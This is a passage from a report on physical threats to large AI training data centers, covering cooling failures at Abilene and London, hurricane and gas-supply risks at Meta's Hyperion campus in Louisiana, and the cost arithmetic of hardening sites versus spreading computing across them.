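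Bloomberg did not give the date, the temperature or the number of buildings, or say which machinery failed. The outage probably happened in January. The National Weather Service's *Climate and Weather Summary for February 2026* (2026) describes Abilene's warmest February on record. The month's coldest reading was 22°F (−6°C) on February 1, and every afternoon reached at least 55°F (13°C). On January 25, the National Weather Service (2026) issued winter weather warnings and advisories for a region that included Abilene.

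Epoch AI estimates that only two of the eight buildings were fully operational that winter, with a combined 206 MW of IT power. The second reached full operation around December 24, about a month before the cold arrived. If both buildings stopped, each idle day cost about $4.3 million on the five-year basis used earlier.

### Oracle's denial and the dropped expansion

Bloomberg wrote that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle, which leases the buildings, and Crusoe, which developed them. Both companies replied that their relationship was strong and the campus was progressing quickly. On March 9, Oracle called recent reports about the site "false and incorrect," according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle said two buildings were fully operational and the rest of the campus was on schedule. Both statements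 could be true even if the buildings had stopped for several days in January.

The abandoned lease would have expanded the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. The outage may have made the negotiations harder, but Bloomberg's sources blamed their collapse on financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its needs. Sachin Katti, an OpenAI infrastructure executive, said the company chose to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Gardizy, a reporter at The Information, wrote that OpenAI had turned down the expansion several weeks earlier and that Oracle still planned to expand for a different customer until the weekend before Bloomberg's article.

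The outage did not deter every customer. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the existing one, with the same general type of cooling. Each of its two buildings will have 336 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as a current Abilene building, so a cooling failure that stops one building would idle far more chips.

### How heat leaves a liquid-cooled rack

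Liquid cooling moves heat from the chips to the outdoors in four steps:

1. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on each chip. The chip's heat passes into the metal and then into the coolant flowing through the channels.
2. Pumps push the coolant around a closed loop that connects the cold plates to a heat exchanger.
3. In the heat exchanger, the warm coolant flows along one side of thin metal plates while the building's cooling water flows along the other. Heat crosses the metal, but the liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the narrow channels.
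4. The building's water carries the heat to a chiller. There a refrigerant absorbs the heat, a compressor makes the refrigerant hotter than the outside air, and fans blow air past it to take the heat away.

Abilene uses air-cooled chillers of this kind, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). The building water circulates in a closed loop and does not evaporate. Each building's loop holds a million gallons (3.8 million liters).

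Severe cold can stop a cooling system, even though cold air makes the last step of cooling easier. A chiller's refrigerant pressure can fall too low, which makes the controls switch the machine off. Ice can block fans, and water can freeze in instruments, as it did at Texas power plants in 2021. Still water in an outdoor pipe can also freeze and burst the pipe. It is not publicly known whether any of these happened at Abilene.

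### How quickly dense racks overheat

If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the loop absorbs the heat for a while. One Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power, and warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,200 joules. The time for all the water to warm by 10°C is therefore

(3.8 million kg × 4,200 J/kg·°C × 10°C) / 103 million W ≈ 1,550 seconds

or about 26 minutes. This assumes that all the water circulates evenly and that the chips run at full power. It is enough time to save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way.

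If the pumps stop, most of that water can no longer cool the chips. Suppose a chip drawing 1,000 watts has a cold plate with half a kilogram of copper and 50 milliliters of coolant. Together they absorb about 400 joules per degree, so they warm by about 2.5°C a second, or 40°C in 16 seconds. Chips slow down and then shut off before they burn out, so they usually stop suddenly without permanent damage. However, a checkpoint that takes a minute to save would not finish in time.

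A less dense data center has much longer before it overheats. On July 15, 2026, the pumps stopped at a site in the Netherlands that Google uses for cloud services. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) reports that network switches were above 60°C after 41 minutes, six storage clusters had shut themselves down after 68 minutes, and the hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit for its machines, after 2 hours and 5 minutes.

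Google blamed the summer outage on an electrical fault, not hot weather. Grid voltage dropped for 3 milliseconds, which disabled the controller that should have restarted the pumps. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was reaching them. A second cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. Staff eventually restarted the pumps by hand, and cooling fully recovered 4 hours and 41 minutes after the fault. Some customers had to wait until the next morning for service to recover.

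### Why working power did not keep Abilene running

Abilene draws power from the Texas grid and its own gas plant. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* uses permit documents to put the plant's initial capacity at 360 MW and satellite images to date its completion to January 2026.

Crusoe said in 2025 that the plant would "ultimately" provide backup power instead of diesel generators, and Oracle (2025) described the same role. In September 2026, however, the plant was still part of the everyday supply. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that Crusoe's data-center chief, Chris Dolan, said it was supplementing limited utility power while the company waited for more grid capacity. Saxena gives the plant's capacity as 300 MW.

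Even once it becomes a backup, a plant of 300 to 360 MW could supply only 25 to 30 percent of the power for a 1.2 GW campus. Crusoe has ordered enough turbines for nearly 1 GW, but according to Cleanview, it has not said where it will install them.

More generators would probably not have prevented the winter outage. The Texas grid had no systemwide outages during the January storm, and Bloomberg's sources blamed the cooling machinery and did not mention a power failure. A second power source can restart a chiller that has lost electricity, but it cannot repair one that the weather has disabled. If the power stays on, the chips also keep producing heat until the operator stops them.

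### London, July 19, 2022

The temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time on July 19, 2022. London reached 39°C in the late afternoon, according to Computing, a British trade publication. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reported that the temperature there stayed above 35°C well into the evening.

Google's account, in Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2022), blames "a simultaneous failure of multiple, redundant cooling systems" combined with extraordinary outdoor heat. Converted to London time, the events were:

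| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 2:33 p.m. | Engineers receive an alert about two cooling systems |
| 4:06 p.m. | Google stops 42 percent of the region's low-priority virtual machines, partly to reduce heat |
| 6:05 p.m. | Google decides to power down the data center |
| 10:13 p.m. | Technicians finish repairing the cooling |
| July 20, 12:28 p.m. | Google restores most cloud services |
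| July 21, 5:20 a.m. | Google closes the incident |

Google shut down the servers to avoid a longer outage or damage to the machines. The building held about 35 percent of the virtual machines in one of Google's three London availability zones. The repair ended about four hours after the shutdown, but restoring most services took another 14 hours because engineers had to restart them in a careful order.

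Google's engineers mistakenly spread the problem beyond the building. They meant to route internal traffic away from the affected zone but routed it away from all three zones, and they took about six hours to correct the error. Some customers could not read stored files even though copies existed in other zones.

Oracle confirmed a problem with "cooling infrastructure" in its London cloud region, Bicheno (2022) reported the next day in *The public cloud wilts in the UK heatwave*. Oracle also switched off servers, according to Computing. When Bicheno's article appeared, Oracle and Google seemed to think the trouble was over, although Google was still restoring some machines. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, also had an outage in the heat, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google's London data center outage during heatwave caused by simultaneous failure* (2022).

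A training campus would have lost little work in an event like Google's, because the three and a half hours between the first alert and the shutdown would have left time to save a checkpoint. It would probably also restart more easily than a cloud region, since it has a few large jobs to resume from checkpoints instead of many customers' separate systems. But it could not have moved part of its work to other zones during the afternoon, as Google did.

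### Why spare chillers can fail together in a heat wave

Engineers size a cooling system for a design temperature, the hottest outdoor temperature at which it must still remove all the heat. Sites also need a cold-weather limit, below which water may freeze or equipment may not start. Engineers usually set both from local weather records. For example, they might choose a summer temperature that the site exceeds for only 0.4 percent of a typical year, or about 35 hours. Those hours tend to fall on a few hot afternoons, so an unusual heat wave can keep the site above its design temperature for much of a day. The air around the chillers may also be hotter than at the nearest weather station, because chillers can draw in each other's exhaust.

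A chiller gives off heat only if its refrigerant is hotter than the outside air. Suppose the refrigerant is at 50°C and the air is at 35°C. If the air warms to 40°C, the difference falls from 15°C to 10°C, and the chiller gives off about a third less heat. The compressor can restore the difference by raising the refrigerant to 55°C, but this takes more electricity. An ideal chiller that absorbs heat at 15°C would need 14 percent more, because it would have to raise the heat's temperature by 40°C instead of 35°C. The refrigerant's pressure also rises with its temperature, and a safety control stops the chiller if the pressure gets too high.

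A heat wave can use up a site's spare cooling capacity before anything breaks. Suppose a site needs ten chillers at its design temperature and has twelve. If extreme heat cuts the output of each to 80 percent, all twelve provide only 96 percent of the cooling the site needs. If two then fail, the remaining ten provide 80 percent, and the servers start to overheat. Google has not published the reason the first two cooling systems in London failed, but high temperatures strain every cooling system in a building at once.

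Heat also reduces the power available to run the chillers. Air conditioners across the region increase demand, while hot power lines and transformers can carry less than usual. Gas turbines produce less because warm air is thinner, so a campus's own gas plant loses output on the afternoons when the campus needs the most electricity for cooling.

### The cost of coping with heat and cold

Slowing the chips is often the cheapest way to get through a hot afternoon. After the London outage, Google said it would look for better ways to reduce heat in stages and so avoid a full shutdown. If one Abilene building ran a fifth slower for six hours, the lost computing would be worth about $107,000 by the five-year method.

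Extra chillers would avoid even that loss. At an assumed $1 million per megawatt, adding 20 percent to the cooling capacity of a 103 MW building would cost about $21 million. The chillers would pay for themselves after about 200 afternoons like the one above, or 40 a year for five years. That makes little sense in London, where such heat is rare, but might in a desert. They are also easier to justify for a campus that serves users, or where the alternative is a full shutdown, since preventing about ten idle days would cover their cost.

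Evaporating water saves electricity and works well in dry heat, but the 100 MW hall described earlier would use 4.7 million liters a day. Crusoe expects maintenance of the closed loop at Abilene to use 12,625 gallons (about 48,000 liters) per building each year, so one day of evaporative cooling would use about as much water as 98 years of maintaining the loop in one building. Crusoe says it accepted higher lifetime and maintenance costs to use less water. A site could use evaporation only on the hottest days, but it would have to drain or heat the extra pipes in winter.

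Operators can also run the coolant warmer, which widens the gap between its temperature and the outside air. This saves electricity and lets the chillers work in hotter weather. But it leaves less time to react if the flow stops, because the chips start closer to their temperature limit.

A common solution for cold weather is to add glycol, an antifreeze, to the water. A 30 percent mixture carries roughly 5 to 8 percent less heat per liter, so the pumps must move more of it. Pumping power rises with about the cube of the flow, so the pumps use roughly 15 to 25 percent more electricity, plus some because the mixture is thicker. Filling one Abilene-sized loop with this mixture would take about 1.1 million liters of glycol, or $2.3 million at an assumed $2 a liter. The mixture also makes the system perform slightly worse in summer. Insulation and electric heating cables avoid that drawback,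 but the cables need power during a winter emergency.

Backup power for the pumps and their controllers helps in both seasons. Pumping water through a 103 MW building takes about 1 MW if the pumps have to raise the water's pressure by 3 bar. A generator of that size might cost $1 million, about as much as leaving the building idle for half a day. A small battery could keep the controllers running until the generator started. After the outage in the Netherlands, the site's staff installed a portable battery supply for the chiller controllers.

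In summer, pumps with backup power give the operator those 26 minutes to save and shut down. In winter, they keep the building's water from freezing after the chips have stopped, as one pump did at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in 2021. If the loop lost heat at 1 MW, its million gallons would cool by only about 5°C a day, and the pumps would add some heat.

A small backup cooling supply can protect part of a site even when it cannot cool all the computers. On January 21, 2026, all three chillers shut down in a data center at Brookhaven, a US government research laboratory in New York. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 01-27-2026* (2026), staff switched to the laboratory's shared chilled-water supply, which could replace only one of the three chillers. Several racks of computing servers overheated and shut down, but the storage and network equipment stayed on.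 On a training campus, similar backup cooling could keep the checkpoints available while the chips were off.

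## Meta's Hyperion campus, hurricanes and gas supply

Meta is building a very large AI campus, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, a farming area of northeastern Louisiana. The site is roughly 200 miles from the Gulf coast, too far for a hurricane to flood it with seawater. But hurricanes can bring strong wind and heavy rain that far inland and knock down power lines anywhere along the way. The campus will depend on gas plants that the utility Entergy is building for it, some of which will probably share a pipeline.

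### The campus and its ten gas plants

Hyperion was still under construction on December 1, 2026, when Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*, put the site at more than 2,250 acres. The project's reported cost rose from $10 billion in August 2025 (The Center Square) to $27 billion in March 2026 (Wallace, 2026, *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center*). Meta enlarged the project between those reports, which explains at least part of the increase.

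The finished campus will draw 5 GW, according to White's *Guest Column*. A newspaper column is a weak source for such a figure, but two other estimates together support it. IEEFA, an energy research institute critical of the project, expects Hyperion to need about four times New Orleans's peak power demand (*Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents*, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists says the ten plants' 7.5 GW is slightly more than six times that peak (*Louisiana Regulators Fast-Track Proposal Tripling Number of Gas Plants*, 2026). That puts the city's peak at about 1.25 GW and Hyperion's demand at about 5 GW.

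At Abilene's cost per gigawatt ($31.2 billion for about 1.2 GW of total power), a 5 GW campus would cost about $130 billion, so the $50 billion figure probably leaves out many of the chips.

Meta has kept its own demand figures confidential. According to The Lens' *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026), which reprints an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a judge at the Louisiana Public Service Commission ordered Meta to hand over documents on the campus's power needs. The commission overruled the judge, and two advocacy groups appealed to a state court in September 2026.

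Entergy is planning ten 754 MW combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the exhaust heat to make steam that drives a second. The commission approved three in August 2025. Entergy will ask it to approve the other seven in December 2026, according to WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (2026). The dates and costs below come from that article and from expert testimony to the commission by Kunkel (2025) and Burgess (2026), both on behalf of groups that oppose Entergy's plans.

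| Plants | Capacity | Status | Planned start | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beside the campus | 1,508 MW | Approved | December 2028 | $2.2 billion |
| One at Waterford, near New Orleans | 754 MW | Approved | December 2029 | $1.8 billion |
| Four more in Richland Parish | 3,016 MW | Proposed | March to October 2030 | $7.1 billion |
| Three in Pointe Coupee Parish | 2,262 MW | Proposed | December 2030 to June 2031 | $5.8 billion |

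Any computing that opens before December 2028 will have to run on power from existing plants.

The estimated cost of the Waterford plant has risen by 63 percent. WWNO reports that Entergy cited higher labor and equipment costs, as well as ground conditions that require it to raise the site several feet and use 120-foot piles.

Entergy also plans about 300 miles of 500,000-volt transmission lines. Only one line, nearly 58 miles long, has been approved, and Entergy had acquired 41 of the 320 parcels it needs for it by November 2026. It is asking a court to make the owners of 14 other parcels give up land rights. The seven proposed plants would come with two more lines, about 150 and 90 miles long.

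### Which hurricane hazards reach northern Louisiana

Storm surge is seawater that a hurricane's winds push ashore. Hurricane Katrina produced the highest surge measured in the United States, about 28 feet, in 2005. Richland Parish is about 80 feet above sea level and far outside the coastal zone where the National Hurricane Center maps surge.

Hurricane winds can reach the area. Hurricane Laura came ashore in southwestern Louisiana on August 27, 2020, with winds of 150 mph. About nine hours later, its center moved into northern Louisiana west of Richland Parish, and it was still a hurricane, with winds of about 75 mph. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so the pressure was a quarter of what it had been at the coast. Sturdy industrial buildings can usually withstand that, but trees and local power lines often can't. A falling tree killed a man in Jackson Parish, in the north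 of the state, and the federal government made disaster aid available to residents of Ouachita Parish, next to Richland.

Rain can be a greater danger to the buildings themselves, even without a hurricane. In March 2016, storms dropped more than 20 inches on parts of northern Louisiana within a few days. That much rain on 2,250 acres is about 4.6 million cubic meters of water. Roofs and paving keep it from soaking into the ground, and flat farmland drains slowly, so a campus needs large drains and ponds. Its transformers, switchboards and pumps also need to stand above the highest expected water level. Raising them during construction is much cheaper than replacing them after a flood, and the waits for large power transformers are long.

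Tornadoes can form in a hurricane's outer bands or in ordinary spring storms. A tornado rated EF3, the third-highest level on the US damage scale, hit the nearby city of Monroe in April 2020. Most tornadoes are narrow, so one that struck the campus would probably damage only a few buildings.

By simple geometry, a tornado that travels 5 miles in a random direction is about 30 times as likely to cross a straight 150-mile power line as to touch a compact 2,250-acre campus. A campus can therefore lose power in a storm that never touches it. However, a crossing does not always bring a line down, and crews can replace a few pylons faster than a builder can replace a data hall.

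### How Ida blacked out New Orleans

Hurricane Ida hit southeastern Louisiana on August 29, 2021, also with winds of 150 mph. The levees around New Orleans held and most of the city's buildings survived, but all eight transmission lines that brought power into the city failed. Entergy had to replace about 30,000 damaged utility poles across its territory.

The blackout happened even though Entergy had opened a gas plant in New Orleans the year before, partly to power the city if its transmission lines failed. The first customers waited more than two days for electricity, and most of the city waited about ten days. Restoring power is slow because engineers have to check damaged equipment before they energize it, then reconnect customers in small steps to keep supply and demand balanced.

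Entergy is building one of the Hyperion plants at the Waterford site, where an existing nuclear plant lost outside power during Hurricane Ida and relied on emergency diesel generators. A power plant can therefore survive a hurricane but be unable to deliver electricity.

A storm like Ida would mainly cause a long interruption at a training campus. Ten idle days would cost about $170 million at a campus like Abilene, and about $710 million at a finished 5 GW campus with the same cost per megawatt. Small generators would still have to power the drainage pumps and keep storage rooms dry.

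Two large gas plants are being built next to Hyperion, which will give it an advantage that New Orleans lacked, because short power lines are less likely to fail than long ones. But nearby plants can power a campus during a regional blackout only if they can start without outside power and adjust their output quickly as the demand from thousands of chips changes.

Having plants in different parts of the state also helps, because a hurricane strong enough to shut down Waterford might weaken to a rainstorm before it reached the plants in Richland Parish. But spreading the plants out increases dependence on the long transmission lines between them.

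### How gas reaches the plants

Entergy has signed a 20-year firm contract with the pipeline company Energy Transfer for gas deliveries in northern Louisiana, starting in February 2028. Entergy says that Energy Transfer will extend an existing pipeline with a 12-mile branch and initially deliver 250,000 MMBtu a day. (An MMBtu is a million British thermal units, a standard measure of the energy in gas.)

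That amount is slightly more than the two approved plants beside the campus would need. At an efficiency typical of new combined-cycle plants, a 754 MW plant burns about 116,000 MMBtu a day at full power, so two would need about 232,000. The contract could not also supply a third plant.

The branch will be able to carry up to 1 billion cubic feet a day, enough for about nine such plants. Entergy has an option to increase deliveries in the region, so the four additional plants in Richland Parish could use the same branch. Sharing it would be cheaper than building a separate branch, but would make more of the campus's power depend on a single connection.

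The plants farther south need another way to get gas. A 12-mile branch in northern Louisiana cannot reach Waterford. According to Burgess, Entergy has confirmed that it will probably need a new pipeline for the three plants in Pointe Coupee Parish.

Entergy says the gas will come from an upstream network connected to all the major US producing regions, so a problem in one gas field need not stop deliveries. However, gas from different fields may pass through the same compressor stations, which push it along the pipeline. Entergy's announcement does not list these stations or mention a second branch.

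It also does not mention any fuel stored at the plants. Power plants rarely store much gas on site because it takes up so much space. Gas already in the pipe can keep turbines running for a short time after the flow drops. For a longer interruption, a plant needs a backup fuel such as diesel. At the rate used earlier for Texas, one 754 MW plant would burn about 150 truckloads of diesel a day.

Hurricanes affect gas supply less than they once did, because most US gas now comes from onshore wells instead of platforms in the Gulf. Power outages at gas-processing plants or compressor stations can still interrupt deliveries. Freezing weather, which cut Texas gas production in 2021, is probably a greater danger to the wells than hurricanes.

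### Three plants and one pipeline

A simplified example shows how much a shared pipeline matters. Suppose three equal plants are each available 90 percent of the time and fail independently. All three would be out at once 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or about 9 hours a year.

Now suppose all three rely on one pipeline that is available 99 percent of the time. None of the plants can run when the pipeline is out. When it is working, they fail as before. The chance of having no plants is now

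0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) = 1.1 percent

or about 96 hours a year.

| Plants running | Independent failures | With one shared pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Two | 24.3% | 24.1% |
| One | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| None | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Average output falls only from 90 percent of the plants' total capacity to 89.1 percent, but the time without any power is 11 times as long. A report that gave only average availability would leave out nearly all of the difference.

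A fourth plant on the same pipeline would reduce the time without power only from 96 hours a year to 88. A second pipeline that could feed all three plants and failed independently of the first would reduce it to about 10 hours. But if both pipelines relied on the same compressor station, and that station was available 99.5 percent of the time, the total would be about 53 hours.

For a campus like Abilene with no other source of power, cutting downtime from 96 hours to 10 would save about $62 million a year in idle chips. At an assumed $10 million a mile, a 12-mile branch to a different pipeline would cost $120 million and pay for itself in about two years.

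Much of a plant's downtime is planned maintenance, which operators can schedule so that two plants are not off together, but storms and cold disable several at once. The pipeline's downtime of 88 hours a year is an average, and could come as a single month-long outage in a decade.

### What the grid could supply instead

Hyperion will be connected to the regional grid, so its chips might keep running even if it lost its power plants. Entergy belongs to MISO, the grid operator that imported nearly 13,000 MW during the 2021 freeze. Entergy's new plants will also serve other customers when the campus does not need all their power.

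The campus will need the wider grid even in ordinary times. Utility Dive describes the first phase as a 2 GW campus, and the three approved plants total 2,262 MW. If one is out, the other two supply 1,508 MW, and about 500 MW has to come from elsewhere. With the 90 percent availability assumed above, at least one plant would be out more than a quarter of the time.

It is less clear how much power the grid could deliver in an emergency. Burgess reports that Entergy planned to supply the expansion with 1,236 MW from its other existing and planned resources in 2030, while the new plants were still opening. A 5 GW campus would need about four times that much. Entergy expects to retire several older units and lose purchase contracts between 2030 and 2032, so some of those resources will not last.

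Batteries would help only briefly. Entergy has proposed three, and the two with published storage times could together deliver 400 MW for four hours. That is 8 percent of the power a 5 GW campus would use, and the campus would share it with the rest of Entergy's system.

Spare power also has to reach the campus. On the day of Hurricane Laura's landfall, damaged transmission lines left part of MISO's southern region short of power, and MISO ordered about 500 MW of load shedding. Some customers lost power in parts of southeastern Texas that the storm had hardly damaged. In a similar emergency, MISO might have generation available elsewhere but no safe way to send it to Hyperion.

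The campus could help by pausing some of its own computing. Burgess argues that utilities build much of their capacity for a small number of peak hours. If Meta paused training on enough chips to save 754 MW for 40 hours a year, the lost computing would be worth about $18 million at Abilene's cost per megawatt. Construction alone for one of the first proposed plants costs about $87 million a year when spread over 20 years. Pausing is therefore much cheaper than building a plant that would run only at peak times, though it could not replace the plants that power the campus every day.

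That option would become more expensive if Hyperion also served paying customers. Burgess mentions that Meta has announced a plan to sell its excess computing capacity.

### What regulators, Entergy and critics say about reliability

Entergy argues that the campus needs gas plants because its demand is constant. The commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* describes that demand as "significant, firm, around-the-clock power." In the proceeding on the expansion, an Entergy witness said solar power and batteries alone could not replace the plants. Entergy also says the new infrastructure will strengthen the grid for all its customers.

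The commission approved the first three plants with one vote against. The Center Square reported that the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association supported the settlement. Foster Campbell, the commissioner for northeastern Louisiana, said he was for it "1,000%."

Critics want the commission to consider more options. Burgess would approve only two of the seven proposed plants now, delay the rest and use more energy efficiency and flexible demand in the meantime. He warns that building seven plants on overlapping schedules could cause delays. IEEFA argues that the project will make the region more dependent on gas and expose customers to swings in gas prices.

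Critics are mainly concerned about who pays, which can also affect reliability. Under Entergy's proposal, Meta would pay the average cost of fuel across Entergy's whole system, including firm pipeline space. Burgess expects new pipelines for the plants to cost more than that average, so other customers would pay part of the difference. A second pipeline would be a good investment for the campus in the example above, but regulators might reasonably refuse it unless Meta covered the full cost, because other households and businesses would otherwise have to help pay.

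### Who pays for storm repairs

Louisiana utilities generally recover the cost of storm repairs from their customers. In 2022, the commission let Entergy raise about $3.2 billion through bonds to cover Laura, several other storms and part of Ida. Customers are repaying the bonds through a charge on their bills.

Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president for data centers, said the company had worked with Entergy so that "Entergy's other consumers aren’t paying our costs," according to Fortune (2026). Meta is paying for about $1.2 billion of substations and lines for the first phase, BizMagSB reported, but other customers were to pay at least $470 million for the new transmission line that serves the wider grid.

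The contracts cover normal operation more clearly than rebuilding after a hurricane. According to Kunkel, Meta's minimum payments for the first phase are meant to cover the plants' construction, their operating costs other than fuel, purchased capacity, and maintenance of the lines built specifically for Meta. She does not list storm repair separately. Burgess reports that the minimum payments for the seven proposed plants would also cover insurance. Insurance could pay for storm damage to the plants, but utilities often cannot buy affordable coverage for long power lines.

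The lines and switching station that Entergy is financing through its rates cost about $1.8 billion. If a hurricane destroyed a tenth of this equipment by value, repairs would cost roughly $180 million, or about $165 for each of Entergy Louisiana's 1.1 million customers, before subtracting any share Meta paid.

Meta's first power contract runs for 15 years, with options to extend it, while the gas contract runs for 20. If Meta left after 15 years and a hurricane hit the following year, Entergy's remaining customers could have to pay to repair lines and plants built for Meta. Kunkel recommended an initial term of 25 years for the power contract to match the life of the plants more closely. She also wanted the commission to keep the cost of any further transmission for the campus out of other customers' rates.

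## What the cases imply for protection and site choice

The table compares eight of the failures described so far.

| Case | What failed | Did the backups fail too? | Time to recover | Computing equipment lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Buildings and their power in two regions | Yes, including other availability zones | Not fully restored after 198 days | Probably; AWS has given no number |
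| Yandex, 2026 | Three data centers | Yes, the other sites could not carry the load | 42 days, using other buildings | Some; Yandex says its supercomputers survived |
| Metcalf, 2013 | Transformers at one substation | No, operators rerouted power | 27 days of repairs, but no outage | No |
| Moore County, 2022 | Two substations | Yes | About 4 days | None reported |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Cables on one bridge | Yes, for most customers | Up to 100 hours | None reported |
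| Texas, 2021 | Power plants and gas supply | Partly; most data centers' generators worked | Up to 4 days | None reported |
| Abilene, 2026 | Liquid-cooling machinery | Not publicly known | "Days" | None reported |
| Google in London, 2022 | Cooling systems | Yes | About 18 hours for most services | None reported |

In at least five of the eight cases, the backup failed along with the main system or could not carry the whole load. A complete record would show a lower share, because failures that a generator covers rarely make the news. Still, the main system and its backup usually shared something, such as a bridge in Berlin or the hot outdoor air in London.

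Recovery was slowest where the damage was inside the data center, as at AWS and Yandex. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says data centers are vulnerable because they are large, fixed in place and made up of systems that depend on one another. Their size makes training campuses more exposed. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, a fifth the size of one Abilene building.

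The cases differ in how much warning the owner had. Forecasters saw the Texas cold coming days ahead, and Google had three and a half hours between the first alert and its decision to shut down. A drone attack may come with only minutes of warning. Warning mainly helps save equipment, because scheduled off-site checkpoints protect the model even when there is no warning.

The cases also differ in whether someone caused the failure on purpose. Attackers can respond to protection by choosing a different target, so past records are a better guide to weather than to attacks. The Berlin arsonists, for example, attacked a cable bridge after the utility had strengthened security at its substations.

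An owner can prepare for cold, heat and floods largely on its own. It needs the utility's help to protect a substation outside its fence, and in the United States it has to rely on the authorities to bring down a drone.

### The arithmetic of dispersal

Suppose a site has a 2 percent chance each year of a long outage. A company can put all its computing there, or split it between two such sites that fail independently and can do the same work. The chance that both have a long outage in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. The chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92 percent, and the company then loses half its computing. The expected loss is

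(0.0004 × 1) + (0.0392 × 0.5) = 0.02

or 2 percent, the same as for a single site. Dispersal makes a total loss very unlikely, but the company has some kind of long outage almost twice as often.

An outage at either site stops a training run that needs both at once, so the run's chance of interruption rises from 2 percent to 3.96 percent.

An event such as a war or a regional grid failure could disable both sites. If the chance of that is 0.5 percent each year, the chance of an outage from local causes has to be about 1.5 percent to keep the total risk at each site at 2 percent.

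| Yearly chance or loss | One site | Two independent sites | Two sites with a shared hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing lost | 2% | 0.04% | 0.52% |
| Half lost | – | 3.92% | 2.95% |
| Expected loss | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Interruption of a run that needs every site | 2% | 3.96% | 3.48% |

The shared hazard makes losing both sites 13 times as likely as it would be if the sites were independent, even though the risk to each site is unchanged. Adding a third site exposed to the same hazard would hardly help, because that hazard alone keeps the chance of losing every site at 0.5 percent or more. A training run that needs both sites is slightly less likely to be interrupted, because some of the outages now coincide.

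Hardening, unlike dispersal, reduces the average loss. A 198-day outage like AWS's would cost about $3.4 billion at a campus like Abilene, so a 2 percent chance of one each year means an average loss of about $67 million a year. Measures that halved that chance would be worth about $34 million a year, or $170 million over five years, which is roughly half a percent of what the campus cost to build.

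Dispersal has worked well for ordinary internet services. When Russia destroyed MiroHost's data center in Kyiv, the attack affected only about 1 in 20 of the company's customers, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article. MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, countries Russia was not bombing.

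War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* argues that governments should spread their computing over several regions instead of focusing mainly on hardening data centers. The author works for Microsoft and acknowledges that the company would benefit. His argument concerns cloud services, not large training runs. Mint's *Decoded* notes that small sites near users cannot replace the clusters needed to train advanced models.

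An AI developer can still get much of the benefit by running separate jobs at separate campuses, so that one outage does not stop them all. Laws that require data to stay in one country can make it harder to store checkpoints far away. In *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don’t help*, Adhum Carter Wolde-Lule points out that such laws often leave backups in the same region as the original data. He is a director of a power-equipment company and favors smaller, more scattered data centers.

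### How hazards enter site choice

Developers usually choose a site based on how much power they can get and how soon, the price of land, taxes and local support. In the agreement around Google's campus expansion in West Memphis, Arkansas, for example, the utility Entergy plans to add grid capacity that it says will save customers $500 million from 2028, according to *We need to learn to love the local data center* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times. Google has pledged $25 million to the community over five years.

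Local opposition has become a larger factor in site choice. The same column reports that Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned heavily against data centers, defeated the governor of Texas in November 2026. A developer that expects years of disputes at a safe site may prefer a more hazardous one where residents welcome it.

Hazards often affect how a campus is designed more than where it is built. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), security consultant John Bekisz says that many operators choose security features, such as vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, according to each location's risks. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that some operators reviewed their security and continuity plans after the Gulf strikes, partly on the basis of location.

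Legal reviews also make security a factor in site choice. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises developers to check whether a site is close enough to certain military installations or ports for the US government to review foreign investment in it. The government's review addresses spying and foreign control. Distance from a base can also reduce the risk from stray weapons in a war, as the location of Stargate UAE illustrates.

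A developer can compare a hazard with a faster grid connection by expressing both in days of computing. A site with a 2 percent yearly chance of a 198-day outage loses about four days a year on average. Opening a month earlier gains 30 days, which offsets more than seven years of that risk and helps explain why developers so often choose the faster site.

### Where risk changed a decision and where speed won

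The redesign of Stargate UAE is the clearest case of physical risk changing where a company or government plans to build, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources and the first phase is not moving. Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat, told Reuters that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure investors.

Microsoft's choice of Atlanta for its reliable grid is a milder example. Atlanta was the better site for both reliability and speed, so the choice does not show how much delay Microsoft would have accepted for a safer site.

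Meta put some of the computing at its New Albany, Ohio, campus in tent-like halls because they are faster to build than conventional ones. Light structures generally protect less against wind, hail and debris than concrete buildings, although engineers can design them for local weather.

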